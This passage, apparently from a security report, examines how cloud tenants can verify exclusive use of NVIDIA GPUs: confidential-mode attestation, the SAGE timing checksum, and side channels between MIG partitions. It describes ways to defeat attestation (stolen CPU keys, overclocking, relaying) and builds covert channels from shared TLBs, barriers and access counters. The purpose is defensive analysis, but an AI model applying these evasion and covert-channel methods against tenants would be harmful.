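The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the H100's eight copy engines for secure transfers has separate keys for the two directions and for kernel and user programs, which gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32.

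### The protected memory region

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so to load a model's weights, for example, the VM encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected region. Results return the same way. Each message has a counter value, so the receiver rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

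Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine from all other memory, so a faulty or malicious GPU program can't write unencrypted weights to the bounce buffer.

In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks most of the host's usual access. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading, 4 bytes at a time, the entire 16 MB area through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 of the roughly 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA has not published what these remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them.

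According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the server's management controller is also limited to reading general information about the card's health, and the GPU disables its debugging port and performance counters.

Gu and colleagues inferred some of their reconstruction. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up the mode and produces reports, but according to the patents, SEC2 does both. The researchers follow the patents and note that the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. They could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2. They also could not see inside CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running computations, so they call their account of how it protects commands and data "reasoned speculation".

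The host can still observe some of the GPU's activity. Gu and colleagues found that messages between the driver and the GSP had unencrypted headers, and that large transfers through the GSP took measurably longer than small ones. An operator could use the headers and timing to estimate what a tenant is doing, even if no other customer has access to the GPU.

### What the GPU's report contains

NVIDIA gives every GPU a unique identity key during manufacture. The GPU uses it to certify a second key, which signs the reports. A program in the confidential VM checks a report in this order:

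1. It collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU's signing key back to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver.
2. It replaces the last certificate with its own trusted copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It requests the report and verifies the signature.
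4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for them.
5. It compares these with the report's measurements. There are 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

Gu and colleagues describe no field for the partitioning mode or the number of VMs using the GPU. One of the 64 records might cover a configuration that includes the partitioning mode, and a partitioned GPU would then fail the comparison. But a tenant cannot tell from the report whether any record does, because a hash does not reveal which settings went into it.

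The GPU's evidence does cover at least one setting. NVIDIA's release notes say that a GPU fails attestation when it is in a development mode that turns the performance counters back on. NVIDIA could presumably make partitioning visible in the same way, if it doesn't already.

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that passed-through GPUs "are not shared among VMs". This is how passthrough is supposed to work, but the VM still has to verify that the host is not sharing its GPU.

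### Whether a second VM could use the same GPU

The encrypted session provides some evidence. Suppose the host tries to lend a tenant's GPU to another VM for a few minutes:

1. The host disconnects the GPU from the first VM and connects it to the second.
2. The second VM does not have the session keys, so it cannot send valid commands or read the protected region.
3. To start a new session, it has to reset the GPU. According to the patents, SEC2 then deletes the old keys and wipes the memory before anything else can read it.
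4. The host returns the GPU to the first VM, whose keys no longer work.

The first VM would notice that its session had ended, and it would have to set up the GPU again and reload the model. This makes reassigning a GPU much easier to detect than reassigning a CPU core, which a hypervisor can do for a millisecond without leaving clear evidence.

Two VMs could use the GPU at the same time only if its firmware could maintain two sessions. Gu and colleagues published what they call a complete list of keys, and it contains one set derived from one secret, with no keys for a second VM. Simultaneous sessions are therefore unlikely on the H100 and drivers they studied. However, they tested how data moves between one VM and one GPU, and did not try to attach a second VM. They also cite a 2023 NVIDIA patent application on confidential computing with partitioned GPUs, so later firmware might allow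 simultaneous sessions.

A tenant therefore has indirect evidence that it has the GPU to itself. The attestation report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, and as far as anyone outside NVIDIA can tell, that firmware serves one VM at a time. Core Slicing relies on a similar argument for CPU cores, but its slicevisor is a small program that a tenant could inspect. The GPU firmware is closed, so the tenant has to rely on NVIDIA's description of it.

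### Combining the CPU and GPU reports

The GPU's report does not cover the VM that controls the GPU, so a customer also needs the CPU's report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both reports as one bundle. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds a key broker, which releases the key that decrypts a model only after the checks succeed.

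OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has published a draft standard for this step called the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the broker issues a single-use challenge. The CPU's evidence ties this challenge to a measurement of the program and to a key for that launch, as does the GPU's evidence if the model's owner requires it. The broker then encrypts the model's key so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

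OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. Its public test suite is much weaker evidence, because the 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU.

Using the same challenge for both reports shows that they are recent, but the host could have obtained them from different machines. The encrypted session between the CPU and GPU is better evidence that the two chips work together. SPDM allows a device to sign the key exchange, so the VM's software can check that the GPU in the session is the GPU in the report. The CPU's report covers that software, so a remote customer can confirm that the software makes this check.

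This connects a particular VM to a particular GPU, but it does not prove they are in the same server. PCIe can run through external cables and switches, and in principle a host could carry PCIe messages over a network. NVIDIA's encryption is designed to work even if the whole route is untrusted, so a longer route would not break it. The messages would take longer to arrive, but none of the checks that Gu and colleagues describe measures the delay.

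If both chips are genuine and uncompromised, the tenant's data stays encrypted between them even when they are far apart. The situation is much worse if the operator has extracted a CPU's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack:

1. The operator runs an ordinary program outside any TEE and connects it to a genuine GPU.
2. The program acts as the driver, completes the key exchange and requests the GPU's report.
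3. The operator uses the stolen key to sign a false CPU report with the same challenge and the expected measurements.
4. The broker accepts both reports and sends the model's key to the ordinary program.

Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU checks that its driver is in a TEE, so the GPU would not prevent this. Help Net Security notes the same limit in OPAQUE's standard, that a valid signature looks the same whether or not somebody has stolen the key. A registry of the provider's CPUs could expose the false report, as it could a relayed one. A provider could also certify which CPUs and GPUs it has installed together in each server, since each chip has a unique identity.

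Newer hardware could let the CPU's trusted components help control which device is attached. With Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, these components authenticate the device, the hardware encrypts the PCIe link, and an approved GPU can read the VM's private memory directly.

Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as an alternative to bounce buffers on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. But Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for driver version 590, report that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in February 2026, and more is planned.

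### Supported configurations in October 2026

NVIDIA's documents agree on the main configurations for Hopper and Blackwell. The information about Rubin, the newest generation, comes mostly from marketing.

| GPU | One GPU for one VM | Several GPUs for one VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes | All eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Yes | Up to eight | Encrypted |
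| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes | Not listed | Not applicable |
| Rubin | Not yet on the container support list | NVIDIA advertises 72 GPUs in one protected rack | Inside the protected area, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's blog post on performance also includes the B300, with up to eight GPUs, though the container support list does not.

NVIDIA calls the Hopper arrangement for eight GPUs Protected PCIe. NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, and extended attestation to cover the switches. One VM receives all eight GPUs and all four switches, so no other customer should be using the unencrypted links. Someone with physical access to the links could still try to read the data crossing them.

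NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* sets a stricter rule for confidential containers, which run inside small confidential VMs. The operator has to put every GPU on a host into confidential mode and assign all of them to one VM. The rule also covers single-GPU passthrough, so, read literally, it allows single-GPU passthrough only on a host with one GPU.

By contrast, NVIDIA (2025) announced in release notes for its confidential-computing software that several ordinary confidential VMs could now run on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. The two documents cover different products, so both can be correct, but a tenant cannot assume that a server in confidential mode has only one customer.

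The container rule is also an instruction to the operator, whose software carries it out. NVIDIA describes one host program that switches the GPUs to confidential mode and another that allocates them. A tenant can check part of the result by counting GPUs. If it rents an eight-GPU server and receives valid reports from eight GPUs with different identities, it has as many GPUs as the server should contain. The rule does not cover VMs without GPUs, so one could still be running on the server's CPUs.

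### Whether MIG works in confidential mode

NVIDIA's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection "even within shared or multi-tenant infrastructure", which could give the impression that customers can share a confidential GPU. It doesn't specify what the tenants share, and they might have separate GPUs in one data centre.

A customer asked about this in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, after noticing that NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject included a use case with several tenants per GPU and the newer one did not. Another user replied that the hardware might support confidential computing with MIG but, when the customer asked for instructions, admitted to never having tried it.

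A tenant should assume that MIG does not currently work with confidential mode. The clearest evidence is NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form that operators use to record a deployment, where the GPU entry reads "MIG not supported; vGPU not supported". The only evidence that MIG does work is an old use case and a guess. The 2025 release notes also list MPS as unsupported in confidential mode, though NVIDIA might add it later.

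The same GPU model can be partitioned when confidential mode is off. For example, NVIDIA promotes MIG and virtual GPUs on the RTX PRO 6000, which also supports confidential passthrough. A tenant that skips attestation could therefore receive a partition of a GPU that isn't in confidential mode. If the tenant requires a valid report showing that confidential mode is on, the operator would have to find an unsupported combination of partitioning and confidential mode that still passes NVIDIA's checks.

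### Confidential bare metal

NVIDIA also lists a product called Confidential Bare-Metal, which it describes as a way for AI companies to run their models on dedicated machines that they operate and verify themselves, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This would match the whole-machine row of the first table, but NVIDIA does not explain on the product page how the tenant verifies the machine. On a machine without a trusted hypervisor, the tenant would want evidence about all the software that starts before its own, as in the bare-metal version of Data Center Execution Assurance.

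In an October 2026 press release, the cloud company CoreWeave said it would extend NVIDIA's third-generation confidential computing to Rubin servers, beginning with "select bare metal environments". It expected the servers in the last quarter of 2026 but gave no date for confidential computing on them.

### IPUs and TPUs

Designers of other AI accelerators have sometimes had more freedom to change the hardware. Gu and colleagues mention confidential designs for neural processing units and for Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The IPU design, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2023, puts a root of trust and encryption engines on the accelerator. Code and data stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, and the design needs no TEE on the CPU.

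That lets the customer check the accelerator alone, without having to prove that an attested CPU and an attested accelerator belong together. The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot whose CPU software handles unencrypted prompts, because that software would still need protection.

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post written no earlier than November 2025. Without a signed report from the TPU, a customer would have to rely on Google's account of who else was using the chip. According to the same post, AI companies such as Anthropic now use NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips together. If a company copies the same weights to all three, those weights are only as secure as they are on the least secure chip.

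## Testing a GPU without trusting its clock

The best evidence that a confidential GPU serves one VM at a time comes from firmware that only NVIDIA can inspect. Older GPUs have no confidential mode. In either case, a tenant might test the GPU directly by measuring whether its own work runs as fast as it should. That requires a clock, and the operator can influence most available clocks.

### Three clocks

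Each streaming multiprocessor has a cycle counter that GPU programs can read. Unlike a modern CPU's timestamp counter, its rate changes with the chip's clock frequency. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from NVIDIA's RTX 3080, whose frequency varies between 210 and 2,100 MHz. At full speed, a read from the L2 cache, which all the multiprocessors share, takes about 530 cycles (about 250 ns). At around 550 MHz, a read that misses L2 and goes to device memory also takes about 530 cycles (about 960 ns), so the cycle count alone doesn't distinguish the two reads.

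The counter may also fail to show interruptions. Zhang and colleagues found that on an RTX 4060, from NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace generation, the counter stops while another program runs on the GPU. On the older Ampere generation it keeps running, so a program can detect the interruption as a jump in the count.

NVIDIA GPUs also have a global timer that counts nanoseconds. NVIDIA intends the timer for its own tools and does not promise that it will behave the same way on every model. It is unclear whether a host can alter the timer.

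The third option is to send the GPU a task over PCIe and time the reply on the CPU. The host carries the messages and can delay them, but it cannot return a correct answer before something has computed it.

| Clock | Who can distort it | Effect of a lower GPU frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle counter | Anyone who controls the GPU's frequency | Work on the chip takes about as many cycles as before, and reads from device memory take fewer |
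| Global timer | Unclear | Work takes longer |
| CPU clock | The host, if the tenant uses an enclave; a confidential VM can have a trusted counter | Work takes longer |

Administrators can normally fix a GPU's frequency or limit its power. A GPU also slows down when it reaches its power or temperature limit. With passthrough, the driver in the VM takes over many of these controls, but the operator still runs the server's cooling and power supply. Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can use its own tools or the server's management controller to interact with a confidential GPU's configuration, but they don't specify whether this includes frequency and power.

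If the tenant uses the CPU's clock, a slower GPU can only cause false alarms, but a faster one is more dangerous because it can finish extra work in the expected time.

### A checksum that fills the GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) uses the CPU's clock to check NVIDIA's A100, an Ampere GPU without confidential mode. The method comes from earlier work on ordinary processors. A program computes a checksum over its own code as fast as the hardware allows. If somebody alters the program, the checksum will be either wrong or late.

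The verifier is an SGX enclave on the same server:

1. The enclave copies the checksum program into the GPU's memory.
2. It sends an unpredictable challenge, with a separate value for each multiprocessor, and starts timing.
3. Each GPU thread uses the challenge to fill its registers with pseudo-random data.
4. The thread repeatedly reads a piece of the program from a pseudo-random position and mixes it into its checksum.
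5. The GPU combines the threads' results into one checksum and uses it to authenticate its first message in a key exchange.
6. The enclave calculates the checksum itself. It accepts the GPU only if the GPU's value is correct and arrived in time.

The two sides then finish the exchange, and the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with the new key.

The program must leave no spare capacity for an attacker. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, and each runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. SAGE gives each multiprocessor two blocks of 1,024 threads, which makes 64 warps, the most a multiprocessor can hold. At 32 registers per thread, these also use all 65,536 of the multiprocessor's registers. If an attacker's code needs more registers, the GPU has to keep some values in slower memory, where access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

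Spare time is harder to remove, because threads often wait for data. In each cycle, a multiprocessor can choose up to four of its 64 warps to run. While one warp waits, others can use its turn, so no time is wasted as long as

waiting cycles ≤ useful cycles × (64 ÷ 4 − 1)

for each thread. A read from device memory involves about 250 cycles of waiting, so a thread needs at least 250 ÷ 15 ≈ 17 cycles of useful work per read. SAGE fills the wait with additions and bit shifts that also change the checksum.

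NVIDIA's tools did not produce fast enough code, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the undocumented instruction format and generate the machine code themselves. This made the checksum about 230% faster. Another GPU generation would need its own version of the code.

### Margins and false alarms

The researchers ran the basic version 100 times. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

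0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

They put the false-alarm rate at about 0.5%, assuming that the times follow a normal distribution. After an alarm, the enclave repeats the check.

To simulate an attack, they added one empty instruction to the program's loop of 428 instructions. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they report was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds above the limit. They conclude that an attacker cannot add even one instruction without being detected. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because even if none of 100 altered runs met the limit, the true rate of missed detections could be as high as about 3%.

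The basic version is also open to a known attack, in which the attacker leaves the original program in memory for the checksum to read but runs an altered copy from somewhere else. SAGE defends against this by making the program rewrite some of its own instructions according to the current checksum. The attacker then has to keep both copies up to date, which takes extra time.

But programs can't directly clear old instructions from the A100's instruction cache, so the loop has to be larger than the 128 kB cache to push them out. The multiprocessors then spend part of their time waiting for instructions.

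| Version | Average time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time for a Xeon CPU to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.494 s | 99% | 102 s |
| Basic, with one added instruction | 0.498 s | 98% | 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.131 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an additional inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

The self-modifying version leaves a quarter of the GPU's speed unused, which Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge makes added instructions harder to detect. An inner loop uses the idle time, but with it the CPU needs 39 minutes to check one answer, which they consider impractical. The 0.2-millisecond margin therefore applies only to a version without protection against the copying attack. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could solve the problem by providing an instruction that clears the instruction cache.

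### Overclocking and faster GPUs

SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, and that software cannot change them. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic if the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. They want to stop a remote attacker who has taken over the server's software, but a tenant in a hostile cloud also has to worry about the operator.

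An operator could defeat the time limit with very little overclocking. The added instruction lengthened the average run by 0.73%, so on a GPU that normally ran at 1,400 MHz, raising the frequency by about 10 MHz would hide the difference. The operator could also lower the frequency while the tenant measured the normal time, then restore it for the test. A tenant would need reference times measured on a trusted machine, with the GPU running at the highest speed it can reach.

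The enclave's clock is another weak point, because Ivanov and colleagues measure time on the CPU but do not name a clock that the host cannot change. If the host slowed the enclave's clock by 1%, a run would appear about 5 milliseconds shorter, more than enough to hide the added instruction. A confidential VM with a trusted timestamp counter would be a better verifier, though they did not test one.

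The host might also forward the challenge to a faster GPU. To prevent this within a single server, SAGE checks all the GPUs in order, starting with the most powerful, and keeps each one under the verifier's control while it checks the next. This works only if the verifier knows about every GPU.

To detect a GPU answering from another server, Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay and propose making the checksum short enough for that delay to be detectable. Their half-second version is much too long for this. If the other GPU is twice as fast and the network adds 0.1 milliseconds, the faster GPU saves about 247 milliseconds and its answer arrives well before the limit. For the network delay to cancel the saving, the checksum would have to take no more than 0.2 milliseconds on the expected GPU. The paper reports no test that short.

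Newer GPUs can instead prove their identity by signing a report with a hardware key. Ivanov and colleagues recommend using this method together with SAGE, because SAGE does not depend on a manufacturer's key that somebody might steal.

### From unaltered code to exclusive use

SAGE was built to prove that unaltered code has started on the GPU, not that the tenant has the GPU to itself. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a second program running at the same time would noticeably delay the checksum, but their experiment changed the checksum program instead of running another program beside it. SAGE's ability to detect neighbours is therefore inferred from its design.

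The checksum test should work well against some kinds of sharing. If the operator sold a tenant one-seventh of a GPU as a whole one, the checksum would take about seven times as long. A neighbour that used the GPU half the time would roughly double the checksum's running time, to about a second.

Brief use would be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues measured how long programs keep a shared GPU before giving up their turn. The shortest turn was about 0.17 milliseconds, and only about 0.04% were under 1 millisecond. SAGE's limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, so it would usually miss a neighbour that took a single 1-millisecond turn during the test. A program that only copied data might also cause little delay, because the checksum covers just 0.5 MB, which fits in the A100's 40 MB L2 cache, and so makes little use of device memory.

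The host can also pause a neighbour for the half-second the test takes. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, claimed that the tenant's program could prevent sharing afterwards by making all its threads wait for one another at certain points, because it and any other running program would then block each other permanently. This might detect a program that occupied some of the multiprocessors at the same time, but programs that take turns with the whole GPU would not block each other.

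The 2023 version omits this claim and requires users to write programs that fill the GPU. That leaves less room for other programs to run at the same time, but it does not stop the host from switching the GPU to another program. The requirement is also hard for a chatbot to meet, since it may be idle between requests.

### Sensing cache activity without a clock

Invalidate+Compare detects other programs' use of a GPU's L2 cache without measuring time. It relies on an instruction called discard, which removes data from the cache without saving changes to device memory. In outline:

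1. The measuring program changes some values. The new values are in the L2 cache, while device memory still has the old ones.
2. It waits for another program to have a turn on the GPU.
3. It discards its cached values and reads them again.

If the other program needed that part of the cache, the GPU saved the changes to device memory to make room, so the measuring program reads the new value. If the changes were still in the cache, the discard erased them, and the measuring program reads the old value. The result does not depend on the GPU's frequency. The measuring program can repeat this for seven values in each cache set to rate the other program's activity from 0 to 7.

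Zhang and colleagues tested the method by identifying which of 50 websites a browser was displaying. A classifier trained on the cache measurements averaged 98.4% accuracy on an RTX 3060, 98.9% on an RTX 3080 and 99.0% on an RTX 4060. When they trained it on one computer and tested it on another with the same GPU model, accuracy was 97.7%. A week after training, accuracy had fallen to 82.4% because the websites had changed.

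These figures measure how well the method distinguishes known activities, not how often it would detect an unknown neighbour. Switching between programs disturbed many cache sets, even when the other program ran an empty loop. This was a problem for Zhang and colleagues, but it could make detection easier for a tenant that only wants to know whether anyone else is there.

Their method for detecting these switches may be even more useful to a tenant. Each multiprocessor has its own L1 cache, and the GPU does not keep these caches consistent. One multiprocessor continually increases a variable while the others keep reading old copies from their L1 caches. The GPU clears the L1 caches when it switches to another program, so the other multiprocessors read a new value after it switches back, which reveals the switch.

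This worked on both Ampere and Ada GPUs. Zhang and colleagues used it only to time their cache measurements, so using it to check for neighbours is again an inference. The tenant's own programs could cause false alarms. The test would also miss a neighbour that did not take turns with the tenant, such as one that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service had merged into the same GPU context (the GPU's equivalent of a process).

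The pattern in which programs take turns on a GPU can reveal more than a neighbour's presence. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) uses it to infer the structure of another program's neural network. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly reported items, was 94.4%, or 73.7% with added noise.

### Prospects for a GPU data-race test

HyperRace, the CPU test by Chen and colleagues, relies on threads exchanging values faster when they share a core than when they run on different cores. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the GPU researchers describe an equivalent test for GPU multiprocessors, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

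The GPU's caches could simplify such a test by making its result depend much less on relative speeds than HyperRace's does. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two multiprocessors loaded the same data, then one changed it to 1 and the other to 2. The second still read 2 after the first had discarded its copy and gone back to the original value in device memory. If two threads on different multiprocessors raced to change a variable, each could therefore keep reading its own value, whereas threads on the same multiprocessor share an L1 cache and should see each other's values. However, a thread on a different multiprocessor would also see the other's value if its own L1 copy were evicted.

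But confirming that two threads share a multiprocessor would achieve little. NVIDIA's programming system already puts all the threads of a block on one multiprocessor. More importantly, two threads fill a CPU core with Hyper-Threading, but an A100 multiprocessor has room for 64 warps, or 2,048 threads. A tenant would have to fill it completely, as SAGE does, and repeat this on all 108 multiprocessors.

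A more useful test might combine the two methods. The tenant would start 216 full-sized blocks and use data races to find which ones shared an L1 cache. On a whole A100, they should form 108 pairs, all running at once. With fewer multiprocessors, some blocks would have to wait for others to finish, so they could not take part. The tenant could use this test to count its multiprocessors without a clock, and use the variable that reveals switches to check that it kept them throughout.

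Someone would first have to measure how reliable the races are. Their outcomes depend partly on which warps the multiprocessor schedules. SAGE uses data races on the A100 to generate random numbers, which passed standard tests of randomness. The overall pass rate can stay steady even when individual races are unpredictable, as in HyperRace, but a tenant would need measurements from the same GPU model to set a threshold. Zhang and colleagues' cache findings come from five Ampere and Ada models, not including the A100 or the H100.

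The test would also need protection from the host. A GPU without confidential mode has no equivalent of the enclave memory that holds HyperRace's variable, so the host could alter the test's variable or replace the test program with one that always reports 108 pairs. The tenant would need a signed GPU report or a check like SAGE's to trust the count.

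## Detecting other tenants inside a partitioned GPU

A tenant could count its multiprocessors to find out whether it has only part of a GPU, but the count wouldn't reveal whether anyone is using the rest. This matters to a company that rents one MIG partition on the understanding that the others stay empty or go only to its own teams.

If MIG isolated its partitions perfectly, no test inside one partition could detect a neighbour, because the neighbour would have no effect to measure. NVIDIA comes close to promising this in its user guide. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage saying that each partition has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". Since 2023, however, researchers have found that partitions still share several things.

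### The shared translation cache

Like a CPU, a GPU keeps recent address translations in buffers, called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Zhang and colleagues worked out the structure of these TLBs on six NVIDIA GPUs. Two of the six, the A30 and A100 from the Ampere generation, support MIG and have three levels:

- L1: 16 entries for data and 16 for instructions, for each pair of multiprocessors
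- L2: 2,048 entries for each large cluster of multiprocessors
- L3: 4,096 entries for the whole GPU

MIG assigns whole clusters to partitions, so the L1 and L2 TLBs stay private. To examine L3, the researchers loaded a translation, changed its page table entry, and checked which location the GPU then used. Because the GPU does not update its TLBs automatically, it used the old location if the translation was still in the TLB and the new one if the translation had been evicted. When they repeated this inside a partition, the L3 TLB was as large as before. Further tests confirmed that programs in separate partitions shared it.

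A tenant cannot edit the page tables, but it can measure the same effect by timing its memory accesses. On the A30, almost all accesses took less than 850 cycles if any TLB held the translation and more than 1,250 if none did. Each half of the L3 TLB has a small buffer for translations that L3 has just evicted, and an eviction from a different set empties this buffer. A tenant that keeps its own translations in the two buffers would therefore see slow accesses after an eviction from almost any set, so it doesn't have to watch all 512 sets.

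To test how clear this signal is, Zhang and colleagues built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs exchange data by a route that the isolation should block. A program in one partition of an A30 sent bits by evicting translations, and a program in another received them with an error rate of 0.21% at 31.5 kilobits per second and no errors at 17.5. The researchers then rented three partitions of one A100 under separate accounts from Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider, and got almost the same results.

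An ordinary neighbour produces a much weaker signal. Each L2 entry covers 16 pages, and pages are usually 2 MB, so one L2 TLB covers

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

No partition on these GPUs has more than 40 GB of memory, so a program rarely needs the L3 TLB after startup. On Puzl Cloud, the channel's speed fell only from 31.36 to 31.30 kilobits per second while the third account trained an image-recognition network on half of the GPU. That makes the channel reliable, but it suggests that a tenant watching the L3 TLB would not have noticed the training.

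Start-up is easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues recorded L3 activity during the first 30 seconds of training in six machine-learning frameworks, and a classifier identified the framework correctly in all 600 recordings. A tenant could therefore detect a neighbour's arrival if it was already monitoring, but might detect nothing if it arrived second.

Page size matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design*, a hardware proposal with a co-author at NVIDIA, that sharing the L3 TLB slows programs in different partitions. They describe entries that cover 16 pages of 64 kB. With pages of that size, an L2 TLB covers only 2 GB, which may be why they found interference between ordinary programs.

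Zhang and colleagues also built something close to a neighbour detector. Their program runs in the smallest available partition, watches the two buffers, and treats an unusual number of misses as a sign of an attack. It then fills the buffers with its own translations to mask the signal. A training job in another partition took about 79 minutes with or without it. They intended the program for operators, but a tenant could use only the monitoring part.

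They reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA replied that its developers would investigate, and the researchers had heard nothing more when they published. NVIDIA has since stated that Hopper GPUs mitigate the problem, according to Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, who report no test of this claim. (They are not the group that reconstructed the H100's confidential mode.)

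### Memory barriers and cache flushes

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks between the L2 cache partitions of an H100. Reads and writes in one partition had no visible effect on another, but memory barriers did. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread wait until its earlier memory operations have finished.

The researchers ran a program that did little but count, and recorded its cache activity with NVIDIA's profiler. With the other partition idle, the profiler attributed fewer than 1,000 barrier requests to the program. When 512 threads in the other partition issued barriers continuously, the profiler attributed about 194,000 requests to the program.

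Operators usually disable the profiler where security matters, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. They had thousands of threads read from the L2 cache at once, using a load instruction that appears to enforce a stricter order. When a program in the other partition repeatedly started GPU functions, the average read took 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 cycles in 1,570. The measurements with and without that program still formed two clearly separate groups.

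This signal is more useful than the L3 TLB for detecting neighbours, because ordinary programs cause barriers frequently. On Hopper GPUs, starting a function, copying memory and freeing memory trigger them. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, started about 19,000 functions. Gu and colleagues used the pattern of barriers to identify which of 20 language models was running in the other partition, with an average F1 score of 94.3%.

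Barriers from a third partition add noise to an attacker's covert channel. They reduced the capacity of the researchers' channel from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 1.30, depending on how many other programs were running and how busy they were. A tenant checking only whether anyone else is present doesn't need to tell its neighbours apart, but it must avoid triggering barriers with its own functions during the test.

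On the older A30 and A100 GPUs, starting a function does not trigger these barriers, so the test would detect a neighbour only when the neighbour managed memory or started or ended a program.

Gu and colleagues also found an effect that a tenant can detect without a clock. Whenever a program in any partition closed its GPU context, the GPU emptied the L2 cache in every partition. They detected this with Invalidate+Compare, which checks whether changed values are still in the cache. If all of a tenant's cached data disappeared at once when none of its own programs had ended, that would be good evidence that another program had ended. But this test could miss a neighbour running a chatbot, which may not close its context for weeks, and it might give a false alarm if the operator starts and stops a monitoring tool on the GPU.

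NVIDIA asked the researchers to delay publication for three months and gave them no details of any fix for Hopper. It said Blackwell's stronger isolation weakens the signal, so a threshold that works on an H100 may not work on newer GPUs.

### Access counters on the GH200

On some newer hardware, a tenant may be able to look for a neighbour by counting memory accesses. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly over a fast NVLink connection. This is slower than reading its own memory, so the GPU counts how often it reads each region of CPU memory. By default, it sends an interrupt after 256 accesses to a region, and the driver moves the 64 kB page that the GPU read last into GPU memory.

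Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, investigated whether MIG partitions share these counters:

1. One program read a page of CPU memory 254 times, two short of the threshold.
2. A second program read a number of other pages.
3. The first program read its page twice more and checked whether it moved.

With few other pages, the page moved as expected. With about 360 to 380, it almost always stayed where it was, because the second program had used up the available counters and the GPU had reassigned the first program's counter. The result was the same when the programs ran in separate MIG partitions as on an undivided GPU, so the partitions share one pool of counters.

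The researchers then modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to examine the pool more closely. It contains 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers a 2 MB range of physical memory, and the address determines the set. When a set is full, the GPU reassigns the counter with the lowest value if that value is below seven. If no value is below seven, it reassigns the least recently used counter.

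The limit of 360 to 380 pages is higher than the number of counters, 256, probably because random pages do not fill the sets evenly. If 370 pages fall at random into eight sets, each set receives an average of 46, with a standard deviation of about 6.4. The first program keeps its counter only if fewer than 32 of these pages fall into its set, which would happen about 1% of the time. Some pages also share a counter because they lie in the same 2 MB range, which makes the limit even less exact.

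### Covert channels and NVIDIA's response

Nazaraliyev and colleagues built two covert channels between MIG partitions. In the first, the sender displaces the receiver's counter to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets raised the speed to about 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

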